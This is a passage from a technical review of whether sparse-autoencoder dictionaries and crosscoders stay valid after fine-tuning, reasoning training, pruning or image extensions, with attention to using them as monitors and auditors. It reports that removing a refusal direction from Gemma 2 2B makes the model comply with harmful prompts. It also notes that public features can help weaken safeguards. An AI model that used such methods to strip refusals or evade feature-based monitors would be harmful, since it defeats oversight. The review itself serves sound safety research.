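Kissane and colleagues also found that further training can move the extreme activations. These all occurred on the start-of-text marker in the base version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, but 71% of them occurred on other tokens near the beginning in the chat version. They made up less than 0.2% of tokens, but including them made the base dictionary's error on the chat model larger than the error from guessing the average. A rule for excluding extreme tokens in one model can therefore fail after that model is trained further.

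A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested transfer to a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for coding and a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. Reconstruction became much worse in the Gemma model but stayed within a reasonable range in the Mistral model. The project also compared when individual features were active and which words they promoted. By these measures, some features may have carried over to the Gemma model despite its poor average reconstruction.

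*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test. The team, which overlaps with the one that searched for reasoning features in the distilled R1 model, trained Top-k dictionaries with 65,536 features and k = 100 at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then changed the text and the model one at a time. Moving from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, apparently in percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed very little change, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in their pretraining data.

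These losses are small, but the active features changed much more. The team ran the same web text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens on which the two activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the agreement in active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a score of 0.1 means that they share about 18, and a score of 0.5 about 67.

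On the same tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation was closer to the actual activation than the base model's activation was. The dictionary therefore reconstructed at least part of what the training had changed, using a largely different set of features.

Galichin and colleagues interpret this as drift, meaning that fine-tuning makes existing features active in new situations and creates few new ones. The figures also fit another explanation, in which the chat model has new or rotated directions and the dictionary approximates them with nearby old features, such as the bargaining feature in the example. Both would produce a small reconstruction error, so that error can't distinguish them. Someone would have to read the passages that activate the features in the chat model and check them against the old labels.

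The agreement scores also lack a baseline. A Top-k dictionary gives each token exactly 100 features, so a slight change in activations can push weak features in or out of the list. The score counts these weak features as much as strong ones. Adding random noise of the same size to the base model's activations would show how much disagreement arises without any change in meaning. The scores don't cover the other 83% to 87% of tokens, where agreement is probably higher.

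### A case that matters for safety: refusal

Galichin and colleagues then studied how Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The team computed this direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from features in the base model's dictionary.

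Contrastive selection produced one list of the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model and a second list of 64 for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. The direction built from the chat model's features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's features.

The difference was larger when the team used these directions to change the chat model's behaviour. With no intervention, a classifier judged all of the model's responses to 100 harmful prompts safe. Removing the direction built from the chat list cut the share judged safe to about 10%, as low as with the true refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the base list cut it only to about 70%. On harmless prompts, adding the chat-list direction caused refusals about half of the time, while adding the base-list direction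 caused them less than 5% of the time.

An auditor who listed harm-related features using the base model would therefore miss 59 of the 64 that respond most strongly in the chat model. The dictionary still had useful features for refusal, but finding them required a new search in the model being studied.

Prompt formatting may explain part of the difference. The team measured the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the instruction, so the two lists come from different final tokens as well as differently trained models. Giving both models the same text would separate the effect of formatting from that of training. The paper doesn't describe what the 64 features respond to in ordinary web text, so we don't know whether their old labels would have suggested harm, refusal or something unrelated.

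### Models trained to reason

Neither Kissane and colleagues nor Galichin and colleagues tested a reasoning model, and *Feature Drift* leaves reasoning for later study. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and ran the same dictionary on layer 25 before and after. The 100 features that changed most, out of 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change. Accuracy on mathematics fell rapidly when the team set features to zero starting with those that had changed most, but fell little when it removed random features.

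This comparison depends on each feature keeping its meaning during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite the Gemma Scope paper for this assumption and don't report a test of it on their own models. If a concept rotates away from its feature, the feature's strength falls and the method counts this as a change, even though the model may represent the concept as strongly as before. The random features are also a weak control, because most features are inactive on any given text and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A stronger control would use random features that are about as active as the ones being tested.

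The paper's main aim is to predict side effects before training starts. The team put worked LIMO solutions in the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the top 100 after fine-tuning. The team then measured how strongly these features respond to questions from other subjects, such as engineering and law. In most tests, the correlation between the strength of this response and the size of the accuracy change was above 0.7. The correlations use only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to make them look stronger.

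The prediction worked poorly when Zhang and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The features that changed in the prompting test overlapped much less with those that changed in training. The correlation became strong again when the team used the features that had changed in training. A dictionary may therefore help describe the effects of reinforcement learning afterwards, if its features still mean what they did before.

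### Resa: training a model to fit a dictionary

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual procedure by training a model to fit a dictionary. They trained the dictionary on one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, then inserted the frozen dictionary into another model of the same architecture and size, so that later layers received reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. They then trained a small set of additional weights in the second model until its output was the same with and without the dictionary. The training data contained questions and answers but no reasoning. They removed the dictionary before testing.

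In most experiments, the model they trained was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The scores are averages over six mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 41.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 39.0% |
| Trained with a public dictionary, unchanged | 45.0% |
| Trained with the public dictionary after adapting it to the task data | 47.3% |
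| Trained with a new dictionary made from the task data | 47.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the dictionary transfers reasoning abilities from one model to another, and that it must first be adapted to the task data. The second claim has little support. The adapted dictionary's advantage over the unchanged one comes from seven competition problems, three each on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and one on AMC 2023. The unchanged dictionary led to better scores on the three larger benchmarks.

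Another of the team's results also casts doubt on the first claim. When they trained a new dictionary on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's own activations, with no second model to learn from, the score was 48.1%. The gain may come from making the model robust to a disturbance in one layer. Inserting a dictionary with random directions, or noise of similar size, would test this, but the main experiments include no such control.

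The team also counted the "reasoning features" in each layer, which it defined as features active on both "think" tags in the system prompt and on nothing else in it. A feature that only detects the tags would meet this definition. The best of the 26 trained models scored 49.4% and used a dictionary at layer 18, which had no reasoning features. Layer 19 had the most, with five, and the model that used its dictionary scored 47.7%.

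Wang and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is still predictive, because the counts and the scores both form three clusters of layers. The score clusters are centred near layers 5.6, 15.1 and 23.0. But dividing layers 2 to 27 into three equal groups puts the centres at about 5.8, 14.5 and 23.2, so nearly flat scores would give much the same result.

*Resa* is evidence that a dictionary from one model can be useful in training another. It doesn't show whether the feature labels still apply in the second model. The procedure also changes the second model to fit the dictionary, which an auditor of a finished model can't do.

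### Compressed models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The method keeps the weights that are both large and connected to strong inputs, and doesn't retrain the model. For Gemma, the team compared the original Gemma Scope dictionaries with new ones that they trained on the pruned model. At layer 12, the share of variance explained was:

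| Activation | Original dictionary | Original with a quarter of its own weights removed | New dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention output | 80.2% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| MLP output | 63.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% |

The original dictionary is almost as good as the new one for the residual stream, but clearly worse for the MLP output. The residual stream adds up the outputs of many layers, which may make it less sensitive to changes in any one of them. A researcher who reuses a dictionary on a pruned model should probably choose one for the residual stream.

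Gupte and colleagues also tested how well each dictionary separates related facts, for example whether an edit can change a city's country without changing its language. For the MLP output, the original dictionary had worse reconstruction but did better on all six pairs of facts, scoring 0.55 against 0.19 for cities and countries. For the residual stream, each dictionary did better on three pairs. The original's advantage could come from better training at Google, since pruning gives no reason to expect it. The dictionary with the smaller reconstruction error was often worse at isolating a concept.

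Pruning without retraining is an easy case for reusing a dictionary, because the method tries to preserve each layer's output. The results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning training, which deliberately changes the model's behaviour. They also don't cover quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and is often used to fit a large reasoning model onto a smaller machine. Anyone running a quantised copy would need to test the dictionary on that copy.

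### Models that also process images

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied Gemma Scope dictionaries to PaliGemma 2, which developers made by connecting a Gemma model to an image encoder and training the combination. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the features to recognise everyday objects, flowers and Indian dishes, and call the results promising but preliminary. Such a classifier learns from labelled pictures how to use each feature, so it can succeed even if every feature's label is wrong.

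A second experiment examined the feature labels. The team ran another extended Gemma model on 10,000 pictures from 100 categories, applied dictionaries for the original text model, and listed the features active on the most pictures in each category. At the deeper layers, some labels matched the categories well. A feature labelled as underwater animals and marine research was active on 88 of 100 dolphin pictures, and one labelled as buildings and structures was active on 87 of 100 skyscraper pictures.

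A feature labelled as cloud computing and infrastructure was active on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. The model is unlikely to have detected computing infrastructure in these pictures, so the label would mislead an auditor who trusted it. The feature may always have responded to the word "cloud", and the label may have been wrong from the start because most of the text behind it was about computing. Or the extension may have given the feature a new role.

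The counts also don't show how specific a feature is. Gallifant and colleagues removed features that were active on more than 1,000 pictures. A feature just under that limit could be active on 89 clouds and also on about 9% of all the other pictures.

The paper's abstract also mentions transfer from Gemma 2 2B to the larger 9B chat model. In that experiment, a classifier trained on the small model's features for a question predicted whether the large model would answer correctly. It did about as well as a classifier using the large model's own features. Each dictionary was used only on its own model, so the result doesn't show that one dictionary can replace the other.

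### Dictionaries trained separately

Training a new dictionary for each model avoids the problem of fit but makes the models harder to compare. Dictionary training starts from random weights, and the same activations can support different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose described this problem in a January 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A feature that appears in only one of two dictionaries may therefore be due to chance in dictionary training rather than a difference between the models.

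*Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026), a model card from Kroonen AI, compares the feature directions of two dictionaries, one trained on Qwen 3.5 9B and the other on a version fine-tuned to have a particular personality. It reports features that exist only in the fine-tuned model and links them to invented memories in the text. Such a comparison can easily mislead, because some features can look unique to one dictionary even when the model hasn't changed. A second dictionary trained on the same model would show how many do, but the card mentions none. Outsiders can't easily add this control, because the company released only the base model's dictionary.

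The size of this effect matters for any such claim. For example, 50% of the features in a fine-tuned model's dictionary might have no match in the base model's dictionary. If 45% of features have no match between two dictionaries for the base model, fine-tuning explains at most a small part of the difference. If only 5% have no match, fine-tuning probably explains most of it. Researchers could measure this baseline for Gemma 3 with the repeated training runs in Gemma Scope 2.

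Matching features by when they activate, instead of by their directions, accounts for rotation between the two models' representations, but random differences from training remain. Dictionaries trained jointly on both models avoid the matching step but introduce other errors.

### The training text can matter more than the model

In the *Feature Drift* experiments, changing the text worsened reconstruction about twice as much as changing the model. Galichin and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that a base model's dictionary can approximate the refusal direction if its training text includes enough chat. A dictionary trained on suitable text may therefore be more useful than one trained on unsuitable text, even if only the second comes from the model being studied.

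A single published error figure can hide this dependence on text. The code dictionaries for Qwen3.8-27B, for example, became worse at rebuilding thinking text after more training on code. Their model card, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, reports a seemingly good unexplained variance of 6% to 23%, depending on the layer, but it gives the results on thinking text in a different measure, which it doesn't define. That measure may be the number of tokens that the full model accepts from a small helper model, since the developer made the dictionaries mostly to speed up generation.

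The further training probably turned some general features into more specific ones for code. The later version is the default download. The earlier one, also available from the card, is better for studying reasoning, although it had less than half as much training.

### Checking a borrowed dictionary

A researcher can find most of these problems without training a new dictionary. The steps below assume that the dictionary was trained on a base model and is being applied to a reasoning model derived from it.

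1. Collect complete traces that the reasoning model wrote itself, with the questions and in its normal format. Run both models on exactly the same tokens. Then run the base model on ordinary web text as well, to separate the effect of the text from that of the model.
2. Measure the unexplained variance separately for the question, the early trace, the late trace and the answer. Find the extreme activations again in the reasoning model and report them on their own. Compare the model's output probabilities with and without the reconstructions, since the loss on web text can improve when a dictionary removes the effects of training.
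3. For each concept of interest, subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, once in each model. The angle between the two results is an estimate of how far the concept has rotated. In the example above, this step would reveal the 60° rotation that the monitor missed.
4. Test the label again on the reasoning model, varying the words and the behaviour independently. Use enough examples for the claim. If a feature detects all of 30 deceptive texts, its true miss rate could still be about 10%, and after 100 successes in a row it could be about 3%.
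5. Strengthen and suppress the feature in both models at several strengths, and compare it with random features of similar activity. If the effects differ, the label may still describe when the feature is active, but the base model's steering results no longer apply.
6. Train a linear probe on the reasoning model with the same examples. If the probe finds the concept in new texts and the feature doesn't, the information is there and the dictionary misses it.

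Steps 3 and 4 matter most for a monitor because they test the feature the monitor depends on. If only a few features fail, the researcher can search the same dictionary for better ones, as Galichin and colleagues did for refusal. If reconstruction is poor throughout the trace, the remedy that takes the least compute is to fine-tune the dictionary on the model's own traces and then repeat the tests. Until a feature has passed these tests on the reasoning model, a reading of zero should count as missing data.

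## Comparing a base model with its reasoning-trained descendant

Testing a base model's dictionary on its reasoning-trained descendant shows how well the dictionary fits, but not what training changed. Much of the dictionary should stay useful if training mostly changes when the model uses features it already had, but it will lack any new features that training creates. Researchers have studied what changes with crosscoders, which learn one list of features for both models, and by steering one model with directions taken from the other. Their results conflict, partly because a feature can be "new" in several senses.

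### One list of features, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and collect two activations for each token, h_B from the base model and h_R from the reasoning model. The encoder combines them into a single list of strengths, and each model has its own decoder:

f = σ(E_B h_B + E_R h_R + b)

ĥ_B = D_B f + c_B

ĥ_R = D_R f + c_R

Each feature has one strength per token but two directions, d_B and d_R. If it only helps to rebuild the reasoning model's activations, d_B has no use and its length should fall towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a ratio that Lindsey and colleagues introduced with the method:

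r = ½ · (1 + (‖d_R‖ − ‖d_B‖) / max(‖d_R‖, ‖d_B‖))

They call a feature shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to one model if r is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Three invented features show how this works:

| Feature | ‖d_B‖ | ‖d_R‖ | r | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1.0 | 1.1 | ½ (1 + 0.1/1.1) = 0.55 | shared |
| Rechecking an answer | 0.05 | 1.0 | ½ (1 + 0.95/1.0) = 0.98 | reasoning model only |
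| Doubt | 0.5 | 1.0 | ½ (1 + 0.5/1.0) = 0.75 | neither |

The ratio r depends only on the lengths of d_B and d_R. If they have the same length but point in unrelated directions, r is still 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares base models with versions trained for alignment, therefore also uses the angle between the two vectors. This separates shared features that training redirected from those it preserved, amplified or weakened.

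### How shared features come to look new

The first crosscoders used an L1 penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose that on some token a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the reasoning model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. As in the earlier example, the penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the reasoning model's contribution falls to 0.7 and the base model's to zero. The true ratio is 0.85, but the crosscoder gives 1.0, so the concept seems to be absent from the base model.

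The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. One shared feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two features that each serve one model incur the same total, λ + λ, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

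To detect both problems, they take a feature that seems specific to the trained model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations. The ratio

ν = β_B / β_R

is near 0 if the base model really lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, ν would be about 0.3 even though r is 1. Computing ν separately on the base model's reconstruction error and on its rebuilt activation shows which problem occurred. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the rebuilt activation.

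The team tested this on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. To pass, a feature needed a ratio below 0.2 on the error and below 0.5 on the rebuilt activation. The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features. Splitting a concept now uses up two active features instead of one, and no penalty shrinks the directions. This crosscoder had fewer features labelled chat-only, but most of them were genuine. More of its 3,176 features with the highest r passed the test than in the L1 set, whatever threshold the team chose.

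The corrected features also explain more of the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with higher r closed 50% of the gap between the two sets of predictions over the first nine tokens, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher r did no better than the other half.

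Over whole responses, however, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. This is a concern for reasoning models because their traces are far longer than chat replies. Minder and colleagues report similar artefacts in models trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning, so the problem isn't limited to chat training.

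Another crosscoder design reserves some features for each model in advance. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 36 crosscoders of this kind and 12 ordinary ones on Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. The tool-calling version is not strictly a reasoning model. Strengthening one reserved feature raised the rate of correct tool choice by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With an ordinary crosscoder, the gain was 57.5 points using two features and 70 points using 33.

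The experimenters set the share of reserved features at 3%, 5% or 10%, so the number of reserved features can't show how much training changed the model. Reconstructing the activations without steering raised the trained model's success rate from 19% to an average of 50%, whereas a faithful reconstruction would have left it near 19%. Half of the training samples were tool-use examples, which may have biased the reconstructions towards tool use.

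### Crosscoders for distilled R1 models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) used crosscoders to compare R1-distilled models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with their Qwen base models. They trained each crosscoder, which had 32,768 features, at the middle layer on 400 million tokens, half from R1's reasoning traces and half from general text. They used a simpler ratio, ‖d_R‖ / (‖d_B‖ + ‖d_R‖), with a different measure of length. Most features had ratios close to 0.5, and the number of features fell exponentially towards 0 and 1. The average ratio was highest for the 14B model, which they take as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own.

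The features most specific to the distilled models included features for self-correction and for checking a calculation. Some of the features most specific to the base model were also active in reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark think these only detect the word "wait", because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself.

To test whether the features matter, they removed those with a ratio above 0.5 that were active on words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The distilled model's scores for these words fell sharply, while the base model's barely moved. However, a ratio above 0.5 means the feature already contributes more to the distilled model, which weakens this evidence. Removing features with a ratio near 0.5 would be a fairer comparison. Some of the "unique" features may also be shared, because the crosscoders used the L1 penalty and the paper appeared before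 Minder and colleagues described the penalty's artefacts.

Troitskii and colleagues used the same kind of crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled R1 version, at layer 15. Unlike ReasonScore, which ranks features by their activity near reasoning words, their method estimates each feature's effect on the probability that the next word is "wait":

effect ≈ f · (d_R · g)

Here g is the gradient of that probability with respect to the activation. If a feature has strength 2 and moving along its direction raises the probability by 0.01 per unit, its estimated effect is 0.02. The team averaged each feature's estimated effect over 620 traces cut off just before the first "wait", then studied the 50 features that raise the probability most and the 50 that lower it most.

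None of the 50 features that promote "wait" was specific to the base model. More of the features specific to the reasoning model suppress the word than promote it, so training seems to have affected both when the model reconsiders and when it carries on. The team advises caution about these feature classes because of the L1 artefacts.

They also steered with four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems whose original traces contained "wait". Without steering, 81 answers were correct. The three features that suppress "wait" gave 79 to 84 correct answers, and the one that promotes it gave 61. All four lengthened the traces by 21% to 45%. These effects don't show whether the base model had the features too.

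### Directions the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled R1 version without using feature dictionaries. They ran both models on the same traces, written by the distilled model. In each model, they took the average activation shortly before the distilled model backtracked and subtracted the overall average. The best results came from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

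The direction from the base model induced backtracking in the distilled model about as effectively as the distilled model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, and that reasoning training taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

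The direction has no strong connection to the word "wait" in the output layer, so it doesn't simply raise that word's score. But it is active across much of the trace, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, so it can't be the whole mechanism behind backtracking. The team measured success by how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", and adding random noise also made "wait" more frequent, though by much less. The study covers one pair of models, and Ward and colleagues present it as proof that such a direction exists rather than as a full explanation.

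*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* gives a more detailed account for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled R1 version. For each layer's MLP, a small transcoder called an adapter learns the difference:

MLP_R(x) ≈ MLP_B(x) + T(x)

T(x) is the adapter's output, and the rest of the model comes from the reasoning model. With 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, the adapters matched the reasoning model's response lengths and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gain. When the base model's MLPs were used without an adapter, the model showed little sign of reasoning. Most of the relevant change was therefore in the MLPs, or at least depended on them.

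A language model sorted 7,000 adapter features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% responded to technical subjects, and only 8.6% related to reasoning behaviour. These categories describe the text on which the new computation occurs, so a feature that activates on punctuation could still contribute to reasoning.

The study then looked for what causes hesitation words such as "wait". It found 4,812 features that promote these words and 811 that are active on the prompt's formatting tokens, together 2.4% of all adapter features. Removing both groups cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and more than halved response length. Accuracy didn't change on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

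In the case the study traced most closely, the model had found the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". The features that promoted the word depended mainly on information the base model already computed, and very little on other adapter features. The answer had no meaningful influence, and no feature seemed to check it or represent uncertainty. This supports Ward and colleagues' view that training adds a new response to existing information. It also shows why a feature that promotes "Wait" is poor evidence that the model has noticed a mistake.

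### Steering a base model to reason

If a base model already has the necessary behaviours, steering it at the right moments should make it reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The method has three parts:

1. Train a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories of reasoning behaviour.
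2. For each category, train a direction that makes the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagree. A small network sets the steering strength.
3. Let the base model write the answer. Whenever the reasoning model would choose a different token, use the SAE to pick a category and steer the base model with its direction.

The result is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes. The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B:

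| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base, steered, reasoning | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH-500 | Gap closed, other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 69.5%, 95.5%, 97.2% | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 69.4%, 78.4%, 97.6% | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning | 69.7%, 77.9%, 97.9% | 29% | 14% | 16% |

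Across all sizes, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone and 11% for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the first group. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours themselves. The title's claim therefore applies mainly to the first group.

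The reasoning model runs beside the base model and determines where to steer it and which category to use. In control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement-learning pairs, steering with random directions instead of the trained ones gave lower accuracy than no steering. Choosing a random category still closed 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method, so part of the gain doesn't depend on selecting the right behaviour.

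Distilled models may also score low because the directions have to reproduce the reasoning model's exact next token, and a distilled model has learned another model's phrasing. A dozen directions may be too few to reproduce an unfamiliar style, even if the base model has the underlying behaviours. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training method, rather than the models, could be the limit. Steering a base model towards a version fine-tuned on the same solutions in different wording would help separate style from behaviour.

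Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, controlled the training more closely. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same on MATH-500, at 69.2% and 71.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the base model scored 77.6%, the fine-tuned version 30.1% and the reinforcement-learning version 76.1%.

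Shi and colleagues then trained crosscoders on each pair of models, and one on all three to put their features in a single list. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features. Reinforcement learning changed fewer features, did so more gradually, and largely preserved those of the base model. These results agree with those of Venhoff and colleagues, but come from a different method and better-matched models. However, the crosscoders again used the L1 penalty. Shrinkage is most likely where a concept has become much stronger in one model, so a training method that strengthens many old features could seem to create more new ones than it does.

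The team also looked for features behind the reinforcement-learning version's better results outside mathematics. It took questions that this version answered correctly and the base model did not, and kept the features that were more active in the trained version on every task. Suppressing these features made the trained version worse, and strengthening them improved the base model. Since strengthening them helps the base model, its later layers can already use them, as we'd expect if reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of existing features.

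### New in what sense?

Ward et al. and Venhoff et al. both studied Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version, and they seem to disagree. Ward et al. found a backtracking direction already present in the base model. Venhoff et al. steered the base model but closed almost none of the gap between the two models (−5.5% to 1.2%), and concluded that distillation had taught new mechanisms.

The two results are compatible. A direction can exist in the base model without later layers responding to it, and Ward and colleagues also failed to make the base model backtrack. In this pair of models, reasoning training seems to have added a response to information that the base model already represented. That counts as a new feature only if "feature" means everything the model does with a direction in its activations, rather than the direction alone.

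Galichin and colleagues found that most of their reasoning features had no close match in the base model, which is harder to reconcile with this picture. But rotation could explain part of the result, because the two backtracking directions, at 0.74, would barely pass Galichin and colleagues' threshold of 0.7. Their features may also be more specific than Ward and colleagues' direction, which is active through much of the trace.

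A crosscoder can't distinguish a new direction from an old one used in more places, because each feature has only one strength per token, shared by both models. Suppose both models have the same direction for doubt and activate it when a text contains "I'm not sure". The reasoning model also activates it at the end of every calculation, where the base model does not. The crosscoder can lower its error by adding a second feature for those tokens, with a base-model direction of length zero. That feature looks completely new, although the reasoning model is only using the old direction on more tokens.

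The correction by Minder and colleagues doesn't catch this, because the base model lacks the concept on those tokens and ν is close to zero. They list as a limitation that they can't tell new features from old ones that are active in new situations. Comparing the apparently new feature's d_R with the base directions of all shared features is a useful check. A close match would suggest an old direction with a new use. Finding no match is less informative, since training may have rotated the direction or the crosscoder may have divided the concept differently.

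Another approach is to retrain an existing dictionary and track how far each feature rotates. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, did this with the public Llama Scope dictionaries on a Llama model trained to accept images. Each feature kept its number, so they could compare its direction before and after retraining. They looked for changed features among the quarter that had rotated most. The directions stayed close to the originals when the dictionaries were retrained only on text tokens, but rotated a lot in the early layers with image tokens.

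The model was the same, so that difference came from the tokens used for retraining. Researchers applying the method to a reasoning model should therefore first retrain the dictionary on reasoning traces with the base model, then switch to the reasoning model and measure only the change after the switch. Even then, a large turn could mean that the concept moved or that the feature now represents something else, so someone still has to check what the feature represents.

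### What this means for a base model's dictionary

If training only changes when features are active, a base model's dictionary should still reconstruct the reasoning model's activations well. Its directions remain useful, but thresholds and descriptions of where a feature is active need new tests. Steering effects also need retesting, because Ward and colleagues' direction caused backtracking in one model but not the other.

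If directions have rotated in the reasoning model, readings will be too low, as in the earlier deception example. The angle between Ward and colleagues' two directions would lower a reading by about a quarter. If the reasoning model has entirely new directions, the dictionary needs further training.

Steering and crosscoder results so far suggest that a base dictionary should fit a model trained purely by reinforcement learning better than it fits a distilled model. Measuring the same base dictionary's error on both versions of one of Shi and colleagues' models would test this prediction directly. The prediction is unfavorable for most current work with open dictionaries, which uses distilled models. R1 itself, like QwQ-32B, is a mixed case.

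Several teams have published what others need to continue this work. Troitskii and colleagues released their crosscoder weights for Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled R1 model, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* comes with trained adapters, code and a feature browser. Minder and colleagues released their crosscoders and training library, Venhoff and colleagues released their code and results, and Shi and colleagues released their code. The Llama crosscoder from Troitskii and colleagues is the easiest to start with because ν can be computed for its features without training anything new. Computing it would show how many of the features that appear specific to reasoning are shared with the base model.

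## Auditing models with public dictionaries

Comparing a model before and after training can also reveal training that went wrong. With a public dictionary, an outside auditor can list the features that became more active, read the text that activates them, and steer the model with them to see what they do. The auditor can also search the feature labels for words such as "deception" and check whether the matching features are active in suspicious answers. Researchers have tried both approaches on models whose faults they already knew, so they could tell whether an audit had worked. None of the audits below ran a dictionary on a reasoning model.

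### Goodfire's Llama dictionaries

Two of the audits used the dictionaries that Goodfire published in January 2025 for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both ordinary chat models. The 8B model's dictionary covers layer 19 and has about 91 active features per token, and the 70B model's covers layer 50 and has about 121. Goodfire trained both dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations, so they may lack features for faults that appear mainly when a model works on its own with software tools.

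Some features may also be missing on purpose. When Goodfire first offered the dictionaries through its own interface, it removed features that were never active and features it considered harmful, mostly ones for graphic descriptions of crimes. The removed features made up about 30% of the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B one. Safety researchers could ask for the unfiltered versions. Goodfire didn't mention filtering when it later announced the downloadable files, so it's unclear whether the files include these features.

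Public features can also help someone weaken a model's safeguards. Goodfire argued in 2024 that publishing dictionaries for the leading open models didn't meaningfully raise risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough. That argument gets weaker as open models become more capable.

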